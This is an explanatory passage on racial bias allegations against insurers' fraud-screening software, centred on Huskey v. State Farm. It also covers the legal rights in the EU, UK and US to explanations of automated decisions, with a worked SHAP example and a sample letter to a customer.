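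|---|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% | Less than 5% of the time |
| Asked for more material | 46% | 64% | Less than 1% of the time |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Less than 10% of the time |

The difference in requests for material is the strongest result. If all 799 people answered the question, a standard calculation puts the true gap between about 9 and 27 percentage points. For speed, the same calculation gives a range of about 1 to 17 points, so that gap could be very small. The gap in contacts is the weakest result. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, and this one falls short. The complaint also describes the answers as "one-to-three" and "three or more" contacts, so it is unclear which group includes customers with exactly three.

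All three gaps concern delay and effort. YouGov also asked about each claim's outcome, but the complaint lists no racial gap in outcomes among the survey's main results.

A survey like this can show that two groups had different experiences, but it provides much weaker evidence of the cause. Black and white respondents may have had different kinds of damage, or lived in places where a storm had left adjusters with a long backlog. For example, suppose State Farm asked for more material in 30% of small claims and 70% of large ones, regardless of race. If 40% of white respondents and 85% of Black respondents had large claims, the results would be exactly 46% for white respondents and 64% for Black respondents. Such a large difference in claim size is not very plausible, but several smaller differences between the groups could add up to the same gap.

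Analysts can adjust for such differences if they have the data, but they need to choose the adjustments carefully. Comparing only claims for similar damage would make the test fairer, whereas comparing only customers in the same postcode could hide the problem the claimants describe if the software treats postcodes as a warning sign.

Even a gap that remained after sensible adjustments could come from people instead of software. The claimants argue that State Farm put every claim through the same automated system, so the system is the likely cause of a systematic gap. But State Farm's employees also handled these claims, and customers would not normally know whether software had flagged theirs. To separate the effects of software and employees, an analyst would need the claim files, including any scores from the software, the type of damage and each request an adjuster made.

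An earlier case shows why human bias is a serious possibility. In a suit reported by Claims Journal (2019), a man named Williams alleged that a State Farm adjuster spoke of "a lot of fraud" on Chicago's South Side and in "you all's neighborhoods". A judge allowed his claims of intentional discrimination to proceed. If an adjuster did assume that fraud was common in these neighborhoods, Black customers could face extra scrutiny even without an algorithm, and a model trained on the resulting files could learn to repeat it.

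### Which of the legal claims survived

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, which made three claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the claimants' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a violation of the law. Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed one claim to continue and dismissed the other two (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023).

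The surviving claim, under section 3604(b), concerns discrimination in services connected with the sale or rental of a home. Kendall considered home insurance such a service because mortgage lenders require it, and she saw no reason it should stop being one after the buyer moves in. In a 1992 case, *American Family*, the federal appeals court for the region had already applied section 3604 to insurers that refused cover or charged discriminatory prices. Kendall acknowledged that the appeals court had never applied section 3604(b) to the handling of claims.

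Section 3604(a) prohibits making a home unavailable because of race. The appeals court reads this narrowly, so a homeowner must usually show that the discrimination made her home unfit to live in and forced her to leave. Huskey described damage and a lower property value, which was not enough. Wynn said she had lost the use of her home, but Kendall thought the storm more naturally explained the loss.

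Section 3605 covers loans and "other financial assistance" for buying, repairing or maintaining a home. *American Family* had already held that insurance is not financial assistance, just as a loaf of bread bought from a supermarket is not food assistance. Courts elsewhere have disagreed, but Kendall had to follow her region's appeals court. She also dismissed Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices, because Huskey was no longer a customer.

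### The disparate impact test

A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Claimants do not have to prove intent to discriminate. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, but said that unequal results alone are not enough. A claimant must show a statistical disparity and identify a specific policy that caused it.

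Kendall found that Huskey and Wynn had plausibly alleged all three. They cited the survey as evidence of the disparity and identified the alleged use of algorithms as the policy. They relied on their general account of how fraud algorithms can learn racial bias to connect the two. State Farm objected that the survey might not have taken other factors into account, and Kendall replied that the claimants did not yet need airtight statistics. Her ruling therefore does not establish that State Farm's software is biased, or even that the survey is sound.

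If the case gets further, the court would probably apply a test with three steps. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a version of it in a 2013 rule:

1. The claimant proves that a practice has a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

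For a fraud screen, the third step could be decisive. Suppose an insurer's screen flags 9% of honest Black claimants and 5% of honest white claimants, and saves $10 million a year. The insurer could satisfy the second step by showing that it needs the screen to control fraud. But if a version without postcodes would save $9.9 million and flag 6% of honest Black claimants and 5% of honest white claimants, the claimants would have a strong argument that the insurer should use that version.

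### The McCarran-Ferguson defence

State Farm also argued that federal housing law could not apply because the states regulate insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law that does not specifically concern insurance may not "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state insurance law. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to allow such a law to apply unless it directly conflicts with state rules, frustrates a declared state policy or interferes with the state's system of regulation.

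State Farm pointed to Illinois laws that require fair and prompt claims handling and let the state's insurance director punish violations. Kendall found that a federal lawsuit would not conflict with those laws, because Illinois neither requires nor condones claims handling with racially unequal effects and itself bans racial discrimination by insurers. The lawsuit would give customers another way to enforce a similar standard.

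State Farm could raise the defence again later. In a 1999 case about limits on health cover for AIDS, the same appeals court said federal judges should not decide whether such limits are actuarially sound. Kendall thought this was different from asking whether an insurer handled similar claims differently. But State Farm has said it will offer a business justification for its practices if necessary. If the court then has to decide which alternatives are actuarially sound, State Farm can argue that this is the state's job. Kendall also suggested that the claimants might not be able to seek damages for receiving a "less valuable" policy, because the court would have to work out what each policy was worth.

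### A search for the software

In February 2024 the two sides disagreed about which documents State Farm had to hand over. Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani said the claimants wanted more than their complaint justified. State Farm wanted to limit the search to machine learning and AI, which might have left out simpler tools. Harjani ordered both sides to begin with any algorithmic tools that State Farm used to separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones.

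In his order, archived online in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Harjani observed that the claimants did not know whether any such tools existed. The court did not know either, and "State Farm did not seem entirely sure." He told the parties to identify the tools before examining how they worked, and postponed the exchange of claims data and statistics to a second phase. The central allegation is therefore much less certain than headlines about a "biased algorithm" imply.

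The exchange of evidence has been slow. In April 2024, the court temporarily suspended the claimants' demands for documents from seven outside companies, including the software suppliers Salesforce, Duck Creek and Verisk. By January 2025, State Farm had won a protective order, which the court could revisit, and the claimants had mostly lost their own request for more information (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The parties were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026, according to the Clearinghouse, which listed no decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

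State Farm denies the allegations. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025), a spokesman said that the company treats all customers fairly and is dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously".

*Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, Bailey's article for the insurance comparison site Insurify, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against State Farm. This is probably the September 2023 ruling with the wrong date. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by the claimants' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, mentions only the 2023 decision. State Farm also filed its answer to the complaint in October 2023, and defendants normally ask for dismissal before they answer. The Clearinghouse's list of court filings stops in May 2024, so a second ruling after that date is still possible.

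### HUD's proposal to repeal its rule

The federal government is trying to limit disparate impact law. An executive order directed agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the test to the courts. This was still a proposal on 27 April, according to Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026).

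The rule has already changed several times. HUD adopted a version less favourable to claimants during the first Trump administration, but a court blocked it, and the Biden administration restored the 2013 test in 2023. Outside housing, the Justice Department removed similar provisions in December 2025 from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

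HUD's 2013 test requires a claimant to prove that a particular practice caused the difference in outcomes between protected groups. HUD therefore overstates the burden on defendants when it argues that its rules created a presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differed. Removing the rule would not end Huskey's case, since an agency cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overturn *Inclusive Communities*. But courts in different regions might adopt different tests, and people without lawyers would have less reason to expect help from HUD.

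The Fair Housing Act also covers only housing, so it would not help the driver in the rear-end collision if a fraud screen delayed her motor claim. The main federal law against racial discrimination in private contracts requires proof of intent, which is very hard to show when a model has learned a pattern nobody chose.

### The Kelly suit in Alabama

Gregory and Annette Kelly, a couple from Montgomery, sued State Farm in federal court in 2025 after lightning and water damaged their home. *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes them as elderly and disabled. According to Legal Reader's *State Farm Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination* (2025), they put their losses at about $372,000 and allege that State Farm's use of AI subjected Black and disabled customers to extra scrutiny.

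The court had made no rulings by October 2025. The press reports mention no survey or claims data to support the allegation about AI, and much of the complaint concerns other matters, including inaccurate reports by contractors. The suit therefore adds very little to the evidence from Huskey.

### Private insurers in Britain and Europe

The European evidence about private insurers mainly concerns prices. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris and colleagues requested quotes through a comparison website while changing details about an imaginary driver. They found that birthplace directly affected the price. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

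In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that people of colour who came to it for debt advice paid about £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. People with debt problems may not be typical of all drivers. Insurers replied that they do not use ethnicity to set prices, which could be true even if postcodes or other data have a similar effect.

Neither study shows that insurers investigate honest claims from one group more often than those from another. An insurer may use different data and software to set prices and to assess claims, so a group could pay higher premiums and still have its claims treated equally, or pay the same premiums and have its claims treated unequally.

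Pricing is also much easier to test for discrimination than fraud screening. A researcher can request a hundred quotes under different names, but submitting a hundred invented claims would be attempted fraud. Outsiders therefore need either the insurer's cooperation or a regulator's powers to examine a claims screen. No British or European regulator appears to have published a comparison of how often insurers' fraud screens flag honest customers in different ethnic groups.

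### US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers a close comparison in one respect, because it used an algorithm that did not include race. A team led by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho found that Black taxpayers were three to five times more likely than others to be audited in certain situations, such as when claiming a tax credit for low earners. The researchers estimated race from names and addresses because the IRS doesn't record it. Bloomberg Law reports that the IRS confirmed the disparity in May 2023 after its own review and said it was changing how it chose people to audit.

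The study also tested different goals for the algorithm. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. Trying to avoid audits that found nothing, or focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to increase the disparity. An insurer faces a similar choice, because a screen designed for a high hit rate may select different people from one designed to recover the most money.

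Tax audits are an imperfect comparison for insurance. Tax officials have a reason to choose simple cases, because they can audit a low earner's credit cheaply by post. Insurers may not have the same reason. A tax return also contains different information from a claim for a damaged car. The study shows that a system without race data can produce a large racial gap, but it can't be used to estimate the size of any gap at an insurer.

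### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters while administering childcare benefit. It often demanded the entire benefit back because of a small mistake or a missing document, leaving some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

One part of the system was a model that gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and sent high-scoring ones to an official. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that these officials received no explanation for the high scores. Without one, a reviewer cannot easily recognise when a high score has an innocent explanation.

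The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept unnecessary records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. These official findings came from public investigators who examined the system, so they are far stronger evidence than the allegations against State Farm.

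Officials also used a crude form of guilt by association. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of families who used the same childminding agency because it suspected fraud there. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh. Many had attracted suspicion only by choosing that agency. Insurance customers whose garage has handled other people's fraudulent claims are in a similar position.

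The Dutch case is a poor guide to how often insurers' screens discriminate. The model used nationality directly, whereas the concern about most insurers is that they use proxies. Much of the harm also came from the harsh repayment rules, which would have damaged families even if the authority had selected them at random. The total number of victims also includes people whom officials investigated for reasons unrelated to the model, so it does not measure the model's errors.

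### Sweden's parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to decide which parents to investigate when they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of about 6,000 people the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen about 1,000 of them at random and the rest with its model.

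This evidence is unusually useful because the random group provides an estimate of how common errors were in each demographic group before the model influenced who was investigated. The journalists found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people with low incomes and people without a degree.

Sweden's Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which supervises the agency, concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the requirement of equal treatment. The agency disputed that analysis. The inspectorate's conclusion, unlike a court ruling on a motion to dismiss, was based on data about how the system had selected people.

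The investigations looked for incorrect claims, and a parent who enters the wrong day has not necessarily committed fraud. When the journalists divided the random group by background, income or education, some of the subgroups were fairly small, so their estimated error rates are imprecise. The results describe one benefit in one year, and an insurer's screen would use different data to look for a different kind of deception.

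## What must an insurer tell a policyholder about a fraud flag?

Insurers usually have to explain why they refused a claim, but seldom why their software flagged it. A policyholder may want to know whether the insurer used a fraud screen, why it flagged her claim, and why the insurer refused to pay. The reasons for the flag and the refusal can be unrelated. For example, a screen might flag a claim because of a shared garage, and the insurer might later refuse it because the policy had lapsed.

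The table shows the usual legal position, which has many exceptions.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a screen used? | A general privacy notice, with more detail about any automated decision | Much the same | Generally no duty when the insurer screens a claim |
| Why did it flag me? | A copy of the person's own data on request, and an explanation of any automated decision | Much the same, unless the answer would be likely to hinder the detection of crime | No general right, but insurers must tell applicants about some outside reports |
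| Why did the insurer refuse my claim? | Mostly depends on national insurance law | Insurers must handle claims fairly and not reject them unreasonably | State laws generally require an explanation |

### Notice and access under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data. Article 13 covers data that an insurer collects from the customer, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a shared claims database. An insurer may satisfy much of this duty by stating in a privacy notice that it uses personal data to prevent fraud, but a customer won't learn from this that software has scored her claim.

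The insurer must say more if it makes automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly serious effects taken without meaningful human involvement. It must disclose that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain their significance and likely consequences. Article 14 lets an organisation withhold information if providing it would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. An insurer could therefore have grounds not to alert a passenger whose past claims it has just found in a shared database.

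Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data, along with its purpose, its recipients and any available information about where it came from. The organisation normally has one month to reply, or up to three for complicated requests. This right applies whether or not a decision was automated, so it is probably the most useful one for someone like James Okafor, whose file may contain his cousin's injury claims. He could find any wrong entries without understanding the model.

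Article 22 allows automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, comment on the decision and contest it. Legislation may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law). National laws can also restrict access rights, for example to protect criminal investigations or other people's rights.

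### SCHUFA and when a score is a decision

The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

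SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method. It refused to list the items it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

The court held that Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. It found the effects significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA's score was therefore an automated decision, even though a bank formally decided whether to lend.

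Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ because it had not made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

As the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, so the same software could be making automated decisions for one customer and not for another. A vendor that sells fraud scores to an insurer is in much the same position as SCHUFA if the insurer refuses 95 of every 100 claims with a high score, but the comparison is much weaker if the insurer pays most of those claims after checking them.

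### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her enough information, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it could not.

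When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

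The CJEU instead recognised a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how they had led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The court added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

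It also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For a fraud flag, the insurer could say that the screen would have passed the claim if the customer had used a different garage. This kind of explanation is easier to use than a formula but harder to check. CK's case shows why checking matters, since the explanation she received did not fit the decision.

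Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation contains other people's data. Countries cannot decide this in advance by law, so Austria could not apply its general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret.

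This prevents an insurer from ending the discussion by calling its model proprietary, but enforcing the right can be very slow. The Austrian decision in CK's favour came more than five years before the CJEU's ruling, which the Austrian courts still needed to determine what the company had to do in practice.

### Applying the rulings to a flag that starts an investigation

Neither case concerned insurance fraud, and a flag usually leads to an investigation instead of an immediate refusal. Whether the rulings apply depends on how the insurer responds to the flag and how long the customer has to wait.

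Suppose the screen automatically sends the driver's claim to a handler, who clears it two days later. Article 22 would probably not apply, because a two-day delay would hardly affect the driver as much as being refused a loan. The driver could still ask for her data.

The policyholder would have a better argument if the software automatically stopped her payment and nobody looked at the file for three months. If she needed the car for work, or had to pay for a replacement, the delay could affect her significantly. Stopping the payment might then count as an automated decision, even if an investigator eventually paid the claim in full.

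Her argument would also be strong if the insurer refused nearly every flagged claim. Having an employee confirm each refusal would not necessarily help the insurer if the employee simply followed the score. Her argument would be much weaker at an insurer like the Belgian one, where most investigations ended without a fraud label.

If Article 22 applies, the insurer must explain the flag as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires. If not, the customer can still use the general right of access. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU said that CK could obtain the credit profile the company had created about her. The same reasoning should cover a fraud score, which is also personal data that a company has generated. Where Article 22 does not apply, the customer may therefore be entitled to learn that she scored 78, but not why.

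The duty to give reasons for a refusal applies alongside these rights. For example, under the EU's Motor Insurance Directive, someone injured in a crash who claims against the other driver's insurer should get a reasoned offer or a reasoned reply within three months. The reply must address the points in the claim, but it doesn't have to describe the fraud screen.

### Fraud screens under the AI Act

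The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a standalone system high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The only entry specifically about insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Screening motor or home claims for fraud is not on the list.

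A screen used only on life or health claims is probably not on the high-risk list either. The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the draft guidelines treat claims management as separate from risk assessment and pricing. It is less clear whether a screen for application fraud is on the list, because a suspicion can determine whether an insurer offers someone a policy.

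Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes. According to William Fry, the draft guidelines contain no equivalent exclusion for life and health insurance. A system that sets premiums and also detects fraud is high-risk as a whole, unless the fraud function is really a separate system with its own purpose.

Under the draft guidelines, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so buying two products from different vendors might not make them separate. If a life insurer combines each applicant's health risk score and fraud score to decide whom to reject, the fraud screen would probably be part of a high-risk system. The European Commission also says that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list.

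### The right to explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation using a high-risk system. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

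This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because it can apply when a person makes the final decision. The accompanying recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes decisions "based mainly" on the system's output. The recital also limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide one.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't help the driver whose motor claim was flagged. It might help someone whose application for health insurance was rejected mainly because of a combined risk and fraud score.

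*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

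It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it seems to follow the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in the delayed part. An insurer could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027, and a policyholder would be unwise to rely on it before then.

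### Automated decisions in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited automated decisions with significant effects except in three situations, whereas the new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

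Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which includes scoring someone's likely behaviour. If a handler approves every refusal the software suggests, their involvement might therefore not be meaningful.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation may use such data in a significant automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The driver mentioned that her neck hurt, so software that refused her injury claim without human involvement would almost certainly be using health data, though it might not be if it refused only the claim for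 her bumper.

The 2025 Act also lets organisations rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" when they use personal data to detect, investigate or prevent crime, including fraud, without weighing that interest against the person's own. But they cannot rely on this basis for significant decisions that are solely automated. An insurer could use it to flag a claim for an investigator, but would need another legal basis for software that refuses claims by itself.

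UK policyholders can ask for a copy of their data, although the insurer now has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The insurer can also withhold information under the Data Protection Act 2018, but only to the extent that disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. For example, an insurer might be justified in withholding an investigator's plan to interview a garage owner, but not the customer's claims history in the same file.

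UK courts may consider the two CJEU rulings but do not have to follow them, so it is uncertain whether a UK court would treat a vendor's fraud score as a decision. The FCA's rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, provide appropriate information about their progress and not reject them unreasonably. These rules support a customer's request for the reasons for a refusal, but they don't specifically entitle her to an explanation of the score.

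### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's rights to access data and to receive an explanation. Most states have adopted some version of a model law on claims practices, which treats it as unfair to deny a claim without promptly giving a reasonable and accurate explanation. These laws require insurers to explain a denial but not a fraud flag, so an honest claimant whose insurer investigates her for two months and then pays in full may never learn what caused the delay.

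California has one of the more detailed rules. An insurer that denies a policyholder's claim must list every reason in writing and give the factual and legal bases for each, as far as it knows them at the time. If it relies on a policy term, it must identify the term and explain how it applies. A letter stating only that the claim had a high fraud score would probably not satisfy this rule, because a score is not a fact about the loss or a ground for refusal under the policy.

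But the same regulations protect investigations. California insurers normally have 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it, or 80 days if they have a reasonable basis, supported by specific information, for suspecting fraud. When insurers explain a denial, they also do not have to reveal anything that could alert the claimant to a fraud investigation. A policyholder in California therefore has a fairly strong right to reasons for a denial but almost no right to learn about a flag while the insurer is investigating.

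### Notice of outside reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), an insurer must notify a person if a "consumer report" leads it to refuse or cancel cover, charge more or offer worse terms when underwriting a policy. A consumer report comes from an outside agency and covers matters such as a person's credit, character or way of life. Companies use it to decide whether someone qualifies for credit, insurance or a job.

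Suppose a driver applies for insurance and a report from a claims-history agency wrongly lists three crashes. If the insurer charges her more because of the report, it must tell her so and identify the agency. It must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, that she has 60 days to get a free copy of the report, and that she can dispute any errors. The insurer doesn't have to tell her that the crashes were the reason for the higher price.

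The law treats similar records differently if the insurer looks at them after she makes a claim. The FCRA's definition of an adverse insurance decision concerns underwriting, and courts, including a federal appeals court in *Hovater v. Equifax* (1987), have held that a report prepared only to assess a claim is not a consumer report. The law can be less certain if an agency first collected the information for underwriting or lending and an insurer later used it to investigate a claim.

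An insurer's own records of its dealings with a customer are not a consumer report either, so a flag from a claims network that the insurer built from its own files would not normally require a notice. Someone could have the right to a notice if an error raised her premium but not if the same error delayed her claim.

Some states also have insurance privacy laws that require insurers to give reasons for refusing cover and to let people see information about themselves. These laws typically exclude information the insurer collected for a claim or in anticipation of a lawsuit, so they too do little to help someone understand a claims flag.

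### How SHAP values divide up a score

SHAP is a common method for explaining why a model gave a particular case its score. It divides the difference between that score and a reference score among the facts the model used. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values are a way of sharing the proceeds of teamwork among the members. The contribution of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

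Here n is the number of facts and S is any set of facts that does not include i. In a simple version, v(S) is the score when the facts in S have their real values and the rest have ordinary values. The formula gives the average change in the score when fact i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the facts.

Suppose a fraud screen scores a claim for a damaged bumper using only two facts: the customer's garage handled two earlier claims that the insurer recorded as fraudulent, and the garage's repair estimate is unusually high. The insurer flags claims that score 70 or more.

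| Garage | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No link to known fraud | Ordinary | 20 |
| Linked to two known frauds | Ordinary | 40 |
| No link to known fraud | High | 30 |
| Linked to two known frauds | High | 76 |

The garage link adds 20 points if it comes first, raising the score from 20 to 40, and 46 points if it comes second, raising the score from 30 to 76. Its SHAP value is the average, 33. The estimate adds 10 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 23. Adding both values to the reference score of 20 gives the final score of 76.

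The table shows that the claim would have scored 30 without the garage link. Subtracting the link's 33 points from 76 gives 43, which is too high because a high estimate raises this model's score more when the garage is linked to fraud. To tell a customer what would have changed the result, the insurer has to run the model again with the link removed.

### From a network path to a plain explanation

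The customer also needs to know that the "garage link" runs from her claim to the garage, and from the garage to the two earlier claims. When Vandervorst and colleagues calculated SHAP values for their path-based method, G-GBM, on Belgian companies, direct neighbours contributed to the predictions, but those two steps away contributed almost nothing. If the same is true of an insurer's claims, the insurer could shorten its explanations and include data about fewer other people by leaving out the more distant links.

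A full explanation of the flag on the bumper claim could read as follows:

> We have not yet paid your claim because our software selected it for a closer check. This does not mean that we have found fraud. The main reason is that the garage you chose also handled two other customers' claims, in March and June last year, that we recorded as fraudulent. We have no information linking you to those customers. The other reason is that the garage estimated £3,400, while repairs for similar damage usually cost about £1,900. Your claim scored 76 out of 100, and we check claims that score 70 or more. A typical claim scores 20. The garage's link to those claims added 33 points and the estimate added 23. If you had used a garage with no such link, your claim would have scored 30 and we would not have selected it. Please tell us if we have recorded the wrong garage or the wrong amount. It would also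 help to know how you chose the garage and whether you have photographs of the damage. An investigator will review your reply and contact you by 14 May.

The customer can act on this, perhaps by replying that her insurer's own helpline recommended the garage, or that the estimate includes damage to a headlight. If the letter said only that "several risk indicators" were present, she would not know what to correct.

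*The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims* (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how insurers use such explanations. It draws on interviews with five managers and specialists at four Dutch organisations, in a project with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Under the association's ethical framework, which binds its members, customers should be able to get an explanation of an AI system's results, but at the time of the interviews companies were still working out what to tell them.

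They had made more progress in explaining flags to their own staff. SHAP charts confused many people outside data science, so one insurer turned them into three to five lines of plain language, such as a suggestion to check an invoice or an address that appeared in another case. Another organisation gave its investigators no detailed reasons because it feared they would look only for evidence that confirmed the flag. Such an insurer could still record the reasons and give them to the customer later.

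### What SHAP values do not prove

A SHAP value describes how the model reached its score, not what happened in the crash. If an honest customer and a fraudster use the same garage and submit the same estimate, the model gives them the same score and explanation. Van den Berg and colleagues say this is a problem for investigators because the explanations for false positives and correct flags look very similar. They cite a proposal to train another model to tell the two apart, but that model would also need reliable labels.

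The calculation also treats the records as correct, so the link will still add 33 points if software has confused two garages with similar names. Even if the records are correct, the value does not show that the garage had any part in the earlier frauds.

When two facts usually occur together, the split of points between them can also be somewhat arbitrary. If this garage's estimates are always high, a model might rely mainly on the garage or mainly on the estimate and make almost the same predictions. The points also depend on the reference case, and could differ if the claim is compared with other bumper claims rather than with all motor claims. It makes sense for an insurer to use the points to decide what to check, and to base any refusal on evidence about the claim itself.

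### Helping fraudsters avoid the screen

Insurers worry that explanations would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep exact thresholds and weights secret. A fraudster who learns that estimates below £2,000 never add points may keep false claims under that amount. Someone who makes several claims could also compare their scores and work out how the model responds.

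The objection is weaker for the facts behind a particular flag. A fraudster who learns about the garage link can use a different garage next time, but finding another dishonest one takes effort and may create new links. An honest customer cannot correct a wrongly recorded garage or explain a high estimate without knowing that it matters. The insurer could cut the third paragraph of the sample letter, keeping only the statement that another garage would have changed the result, with little loss to the customer.

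There is little evidence of how often this kind of evasion happens. Van den Berg and colleagues list it among the risks that appear in the literature but had not yet arisen at the Dutch organisations. Those organisations had little experience of giving detailed explanations, so this is not strong evidence that the risk is small. Their staff also disagreed about how much to explain. An ethicist favoured giving customers whatever level of detail they wanted, but said that the models' developers were more reluctant, partly because competitors might benefit.

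### Protecting an investigation

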